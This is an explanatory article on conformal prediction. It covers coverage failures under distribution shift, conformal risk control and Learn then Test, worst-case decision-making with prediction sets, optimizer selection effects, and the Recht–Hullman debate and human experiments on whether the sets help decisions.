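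Most of this improvement probably came from adding a second model that predicts the size of the next error. It used earlier forecasts, cases and deaths from all 50 states. The wave reached most states at about the same time, so errors in other states helped to correct the forecast for California. The long-run guarantee holds whatever the second model predicts, but it doesn't explain the gain over those ten weeks. Angelopoulos and colleagues warn that a badly designed second model can make the intervals less stable, and that an off-the-shelf one is unlikely to be robust enough for high-stakes problems. Ten weeks in one state is a small sample, though they report similar improvements elsewhere.

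### When only new labels will do

Online correction needs a steady supply of true answers. Electricity demand is known within the hour, but a diagnosis may take months to confirm, and some patients never get the test that would settle it.

Without labels from the deployment data, no method can detect every harmful shift. Suppose a hospital starts to receive an unfamiliar kind of scan. Consider two cases with identical scans, one in which all of these patients are healthy and one in which all of them are ill. A procedure that uses only the scans must return the same prediction sets in both cases. To guarantee 90% coverage in each, it has to include "healthy" at least 90% of the time and "ill" at least 90% of the time, so at least 80% of its sets must contain both. Doing better requires assuming that one of the cases is impossible or obtaining some of the patients' diagnoses.

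Sharma and Dutta's results on drawings show the same limit in practice. Computing a separate threshold for each class from photographs raised the worst class's coverage on new photographs from about 20% to just over 50%, but left the share of badly covered classes on drawings essentially unchanged. A class's threshold for photographs was almost unrelated to the one it needed for drawings, and its accuracy and coverage on photographs gave little indication of whether it would fail on drawings.

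Sharma and Dutta also tried a method that uses unlabelled drawings to realign the scores. It brought overall coverage back to 89–90%, but coverage for the worst class stayed at zero. Raising the target to 99.9% brought the worst class to only 31% for one of the models, with an average of 453 labels per set. Only setting each class's threshold from labelled drawings helped substantially, raising the worst class to 75%. With so few drawings per class, even a perfect method's worst class would measure well below 90%. However, setting thresholds this way requires labelled drawings for all 1,000 classes, and the sets remain large.

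Overall average coverage is much easier to restore. Recalibrating on fresh data from the new setting, with the same sample size as before, brings back the original guarantee until the data shift again.

A few labels are also enough to expose a gross failure, and Eniolade suggests using measured coverage as an alarm. If true coverage is 90%, the chance of six or more misses among ten patients is about one in 7,000. At the coverage in the Boston sample, the chance is more than nine in ten. A smaller fall, such as the one from 90% to 86% on the drawings, would take several hundred labelled cases to detect, and the overall rate still wouldn't reveal a class with no coverage.

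## Are valid prediction sets informative enough to make decisions safer?

Restoring coverage doesn't guarantee useful prediction sets, since even random scores give valid coverage. Angelopoulos discussed this limitation in 2021 in comments on *The ML uncertainty revolution is … now?*, a blog post by Jessica Hullman, a computer scientist who studies how people use data and models to make decisions. He called distribution-free methods an "insurance policy" to add to a method that already estimates uncertainty, and wrote that the marginal guarantee "doesn't solve everything". He apparently also wrote an unsigned reply in the same thread, arguing that the intervals are at worst uninformative, and only when the model's own uncertainty estimates were already uninformative.

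### Short sets and useful sets

Angelopoulos and Bates call the score "an important engineering choice". On ImageNet, Ding and colleagues got by far the largest sets from the score that adds up softmax outputs, and a version of that score that penalizes large sets made them considerably smaller.

The summed score produces large sets because it adds up many tiny outputs. Suppose the threshold is 0.95, and a network puts 0.70 on one label, 0.15 on another, and 0.005 on each of thirty more. The set then needs 22 labels to reach 0.95, and the last twenty are almost useless to a user. Angelopoulos and others developed the penalized version, which raises the score of every label below a chosen rank, so labels far down the list rarely enter the set.

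Smaller prediction sets aren't always better. Angelopoulos and Bates warn that the simple softmax score gives the smallest average size but tends to cover hard groups too rarely and easy groups too often. Suppose 80% of patients are easy to diagnose, and a set with one label contains the correct diagnosis for 98% of them. For the other 20%, one label covers 40%, and each further label adds ten percentage points. With one label for easy patients and three for hard ones, coverage is 0.8 × 98% + 0.2 × 60%, or about 90%, and the average set has 1.4 labels. Raising coverage of the hard patients to 90% would take six labels each and increase the average to 2.0. A hospital that chose between these two options by average size would pick the first, which misses the correct diagnosis for 40% of hard patients.

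For numerical answers, Angelopoulos and Bates often prefer conformalized quantile regression. The user trains a model to predict a low and a high value for each case, such as the 5th and 95th percentiles of a patient's likely change in blood pressure. The score is how far the true answer falls outside that range, and it is negative if the answer falls inside. If the threshold is 2 mmHg, a predicted range of 5–15 becomes 3–17. A negative threshold shrinks the range. The model already predicts wider ranges for uncertain cases, so calibration only has to correct an overall tendency for the ranges to be too narrow or too wide.

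### Making some misses count more

Coverage gives every miss the same weight and treats an answer as simply right or wrong. Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues (2022), in *Conformal Risk Control*, replace the miss with any loss that has a known maximum B and never rises as the output becomes more cautious. The procedure picks the least cautious setting whose average loss on the n calibration examples is at most

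α − (B − α)/n.

With α = 0.1, B = 1 and 1,000 examples, the limit is 0.0991. The small deduction from α allows for the new case having the largest possible loss, B. Even then, the average loss over all n + 1 cases is at most α. If the cases are exchangeable, the new one is equally likely to be any of them, so its expected loss is also at most α. Ordinary conformal prediction is the special case in which the loss is 1 for a miss and 0 for a hit. With 19 examples, the limit is 0.1 − 0.9/19 = 1/19, which allows one calibration miss and gives the 18th smallest score as the threshold, as before.

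Angelopoulos and colleagues tried this on images of polyps, growths in the gut that can become cancerous. A neural network gave each pixel a probability of belonging to a polyp, and the loss was the share of the polyp's pixels that the output missed. They calibrated on 1,000 images with a target loss of 10% and tested on 781 others. Over 1,000 random splits of the data, the average loss was 9.87%, with a standard deviation of 1.14 percentage points between splits.

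The fraction of polyp pixels missed is closer to what a doctor cares about than whether the output contains every polyp pixel. But an average loss of 10% could mean that the system misses a tenth of every polyp around the edge, which may be harmless, or that it finds nine polyps in full and misses the tenth entirely. The loss also ignores healthy tissue marked by mistake, so marking the whole image would give a loss of zero.

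Weighting misses by seriousness helps only if the target for average loss is strict enough. Suppose a missed haemorrhage has a loss of 1, other misses have a loss of 0.02, and 1% of patients have a haemorrhage. Missing every haemorrhage adds only 0.01 to the average loss, so a system that does this can still meet a target of 0.1. The hospital would need a target of 0.001 to make sure the system catches at least 90% of haemorrhages. The formula then requires at least 999 calibration examples, and with exactly 999, none of them can have any loss.

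Some useful losses can rise as a system becomes more cautious. For example, suppose a system answers only when its confidence is above some threshold, and the user wants to limit the share of its answers that are wrong. Raising the threshold usually lowers this share, but can raise it by removing a larger fraction of the right answers than of the wrong ones. Angelopoulos and colleagues prove that conformal risk control can fail for such losses, with an expected loss arbitrarily close to B, the upper bound on the loss. This can happen because a search over many settings may pick one that did well on the calibration data by luck.

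Learn then Test, which Angelopoulos and Bates cover in an appendix to their tutorial, corrects for this luck. It tests each setting against the hypothesis that its true average loss is above α, and makes the test stricter when there are more settings. With a chosen confidence, such as 95%, every setting that passes has a true average loss of at most α.

Testing more settings requires a larger safety margin. For a loss between 0 and 1, with 1,000 examples and α = 0.1, a standard bound called Hoeffding's inequality lets a single setting pass if its calibration loss is at most 0.061. With 100 settings and the simplest correction, the limit drops to 0.038, though sharper tests need a smaller margin. Learn then Test also gives a stronger guarantee than conformal risk control, because its guarantee applies to the hospital's own calibrated system rather than to an average over many calibration sets.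 However, it still bounds only the average loss across patients.

### From a set to an action

When a doctor uses a prediction set to decide what to do, the answers outside the set still matter. *Optimal Decision-Making Based on Prediction Sets* (2026) derives the action with the smallest expected loss in the worst case that the coverage guarantee allows. This action balances the worst loss within the set against a penalty for possible losses outside it.

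Suppose a prediction set contains only "normal" and "concussion". Sending the patient home carries a loss of 1 if either label is right and 1,000 if the patient has a haemorrhage, while keeping the patient for observation always carries a loss of 10. A doctor who treated the set as complete would send the patient home. But if 10% of such patients have a haemorrhage, the expected loss from sending them home is 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × 1,000, or about 101, far more than the 10 for observation. Average coverage doesn't rule out a share higher than 10% among patients with this particular set.

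*Optimal Decision-Making Based on Prediction Sets* also builds the sets to reduce this worst-case loss while keeping marginal coverage. In tests on medical diagnosis and other safety-critical tasks, this led to fewer critical mistakes than the methods it was compared with. The user has to assign a numerical loss to each kind of mistake, which ordinary conformal prediction doesn't require.

### When a decision selects the cases

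Average coverage is least informative when people act only on selected cases. If a hospital acts only on the 10% of patients that a model rates as most urgent, every one of their prediction sets could miss the true outcome even with 90% coverage overall. The textbook by Angelopoulos, Barber and Bates discusses this problem as selective coverage, which means coverage among only the selected cases.

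The remedy is simple when a hospital applies a fixed rule to each patient separately, such as referring everyone whose estimated risk is above 80%. The hospital can calibrate on the past patients whom the same rule would have referred. Those patients are exchangeable with the new referrals, so the usual guarantee holds for the new referrals, although the calibration set is smaller.

An optimizer poses a harder problem because it searches for the best option that a model accepts, which is often one the model wrongly accepts. Thind, Liang and colleagues (2026) studied this with three engineering simulations in *Selected-Risk Calibration for Feasibility at Returned Decisions*. In one, a solver looked for the cheapest way to run a methane reactor that would still produce a required minimum of benzene. A learned model estimated whether each way of running it would produce enough, and conformal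 prediction added a safety margin to the estimate.

In one run, the margin covered the model's error for 94% of random operating points. Yet 97 of the 200 operating points the solver chose produced too little benzene, compared with 106 without the margin. Averaged over five runs, the margin reduced the failure rate only from 48.8% to 48.5% for the reactor, from 36.6% to 35.2% for a chemical plant and from 50.7% to 48.5% for a water network. In 6 of the 15 runs, it slightly increased the number of failures.

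Thind and colleagues prove with a small example that such failures can occur at any coverage level. Two quantities u and v, each between 0 and 1, must not sum to more than 1. The model omits u and checks only that v ≤ 1, so its error is exactly u. For random points, a margin of about 0.9 covers 90% of the errors and tightens the rule to v ≤ 0.1. An optimizer that maximizes both quantities will choose u = 1 and v = 0.1, which breaks the true limit every time. At 99% coverage the rule becomes v ≤ 0.01, and the optimizer still breaks the limit by choosing u = 1 and v = 0.01.

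A separate experiment on the reactor and the chemical plant supports the same explanation. In some runs, a margin that covered about 90% of random points covered as few as 17% of the points the optimizer chose. Coverage was nearly always better for points that were equally close to the model's limit but that the optimizer hadn't chosen. Setting α to 0.01 restored coverage for one type of model, but made the solutions about 20–26% worse by the optimizer's objective. A neural network still fell short of its target.

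In 2022 Angelopoulos co-authored a method for a related problem, the design of biological molecules, where a model's predictions influence which molecules a laboratory tests next. The method weights calibration examples by how much more likely the design process is to select them, as in the correction for covariate shift. Thind and colleagues prove that this weighting can't work when the optimizer's choices lie exactly on the boundary of what the model accepts. Random calibration points land on that boundary with probability zero, so the weights don't exist.

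Conformal intervals can therefore be worse than uninformative. The reactor's margin was finite and looked reasonable, but it gave almost no protection where the operator would have relied on it. This doesn't contradict the theorem, which assumes exchangeability, because the optimizer breaks that assumption. The 2021 reply also states this condition, but a user who pairs a conformal margin with an optimizer could easily overlook it.

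Thind and colleagues fix the problem by calibrating on the optimizer's decisions instead of on random points. They have the optimizer solve 300 sample problems and check every solution with the simulator. For a target failure rate of 12%, they accept a margin if at most 19 solutions fail. On new problems, the 22 accepted margins they checked each failed at most 5% of the time, while the eight rejected ones failed 13–20% of the time. Choosing and checking one margin took 1,800 simulator runs. The method requires that decisions can be tested before deployment, which is often possible in engineering but usually not in hospitals.

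### Do the sets help people decide?

Ben Recht, a computer scientist at Berkeley, raised a broader objection in 2024, which Hullman summarizes and answers in *When do we expect conformal prediction sets to be helpful?* Recht argues that marginal guarantees are often not very useful, because people want to know about the case in front of them. Decisions that rely on the predictions can also change the data and so break exchangeability, as in the extreme case of the reactor example. He criticizes researchers for caring about guarantees regardless of how wide the intervals are.

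Recht's most distinctive argument is about recourse, the chance to correct a bad decision. If a doctor can change a treatment that isn't working, he writes, "it almost doesn't matter if your prediction bands were correct". He thinks that acting on the single best prediction, and correcting course when it fails, is then enough to make nearly optimal decisions.

Hullman accepts these limitations but disagrees with the conclusion. She imagines a doctor who diagnoses skin conditions with help from a neural network. Without a conformal set, the doctor might see one suggested diagnosis, or a fixed number of them with unreliable softmax outputs. A set whose size varies could show when the model is unsure and remind a hurried doctor of a condition they would otherwise overlook. It could also distract them with irrelevant ones. Hullman therefore argues that one can't judge the method without looking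 at the particular decision and what the doctor would see instead.

She also objects that Recht overlooks versions with guarantees for classes or with weaker forms of conditional coverage. In *Loving, hating, and sometimes misinterpreting conformal prediction for medical decisions* (2024), she makes the same complaint about sceptical medical papers, but also criticizes enthusiasts. One commentary in *Nature Medicine* described conformal prediction as a tool for "personalized measures of uncertainty", which its marginal guarantee doesn't provide.

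Recht's point about recourse is convincing for small decisions that people can repeat and correct, but much weaker for a patient sent home with bleeding inside the skull. A comment under Hullman's reply, evidently by the statistician Andrew Gelman, gives another example. If a forecast gives a candidate 49% of the vote with a standard deviation of 3 points, the single best prediction is a loss. But under a normal distribution, the candidate has about a 37% chance of winning, and a campaign would want to know that before giving up.

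Experiments with people give some support to Hullman's view. *Conformal Prediction Sets Improve Human Decision Making* (Cresswell, Sui and colleagues, 2024) reports a preregistered randomized trial with three tasks: recognizing objects in awkward photographs, identifying the emotion in Reddit comments, and classifying names in sentences from Wikipedia. Participants recruited online received either no help, the model's top three labels, or a conformal set. The researchers matched the coverage of the conformal sets to that of the top-three lists. The conformal sets used the penalized score that Angelopoulos helped develop, and averaged between 1.7 and 2.5 labels.

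In all three tasks, people were more accurate with conformal sets than with lists of the model's top three labels, by a statistically significant margin. The sets didn't always make them faster than people without help. Since the sets and the lists had about the same coverage, the benefit probably came from the varying size of the sets rather than the guarantee itself. The lists were also a rather weak alternative, because participants didn't see the model's softmax outputs or even which label it ranked first.

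Hullman's laboratory compared conformal sets with displays that included softmax outputs, and found a smaller benefit. Participants labelled images with no help, with the model's top label, with its top ten labels, or with a 95% conformal set. For images like those in the training data, the sets averaged about 11 labels when the image was easy and 30 when it was hard. The conformal sets offered little advantage over showing the top label or the top ten, and they reduced accuracy for some types of images.

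For images that the researchers had altered to differ from the training data, people were slightly more accurate with conformal sets, even though these averaged about 17 labels for easy images and 61 for hard ones. On the altered images that participants saw, the sets contained the right label 95% of the time, compared with 83% for the top ten labels. Higher coverage may explain the benefit. Because the stated 95% happened to be accurate for these images, the experiment can't show how people fare when the guarantee is false. Hullman acknowledges this gap. She would also have preferred to study medical decisions, but it was hard to get access to doctors.

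The two experiments are compatible. A set of two labels out of ten or twenty narrows the choice a lot, while a set of thirty still leaves the person many labels to choose from. Neither experiment tests Recht's claim about recourse, because participants chose a label once and couldn't revise it after seeing the consequences.

Hullman and Recht later co-wrote *Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems* (Liu, Raji and colleagues, 2025), which argues for treating automated decision systems as interventions that change what people do and what happens to them. A hospital taking this approach would compare patients' outcomes with and without the prediction sets. Neither labelling experiment measured outcomes of this kind.
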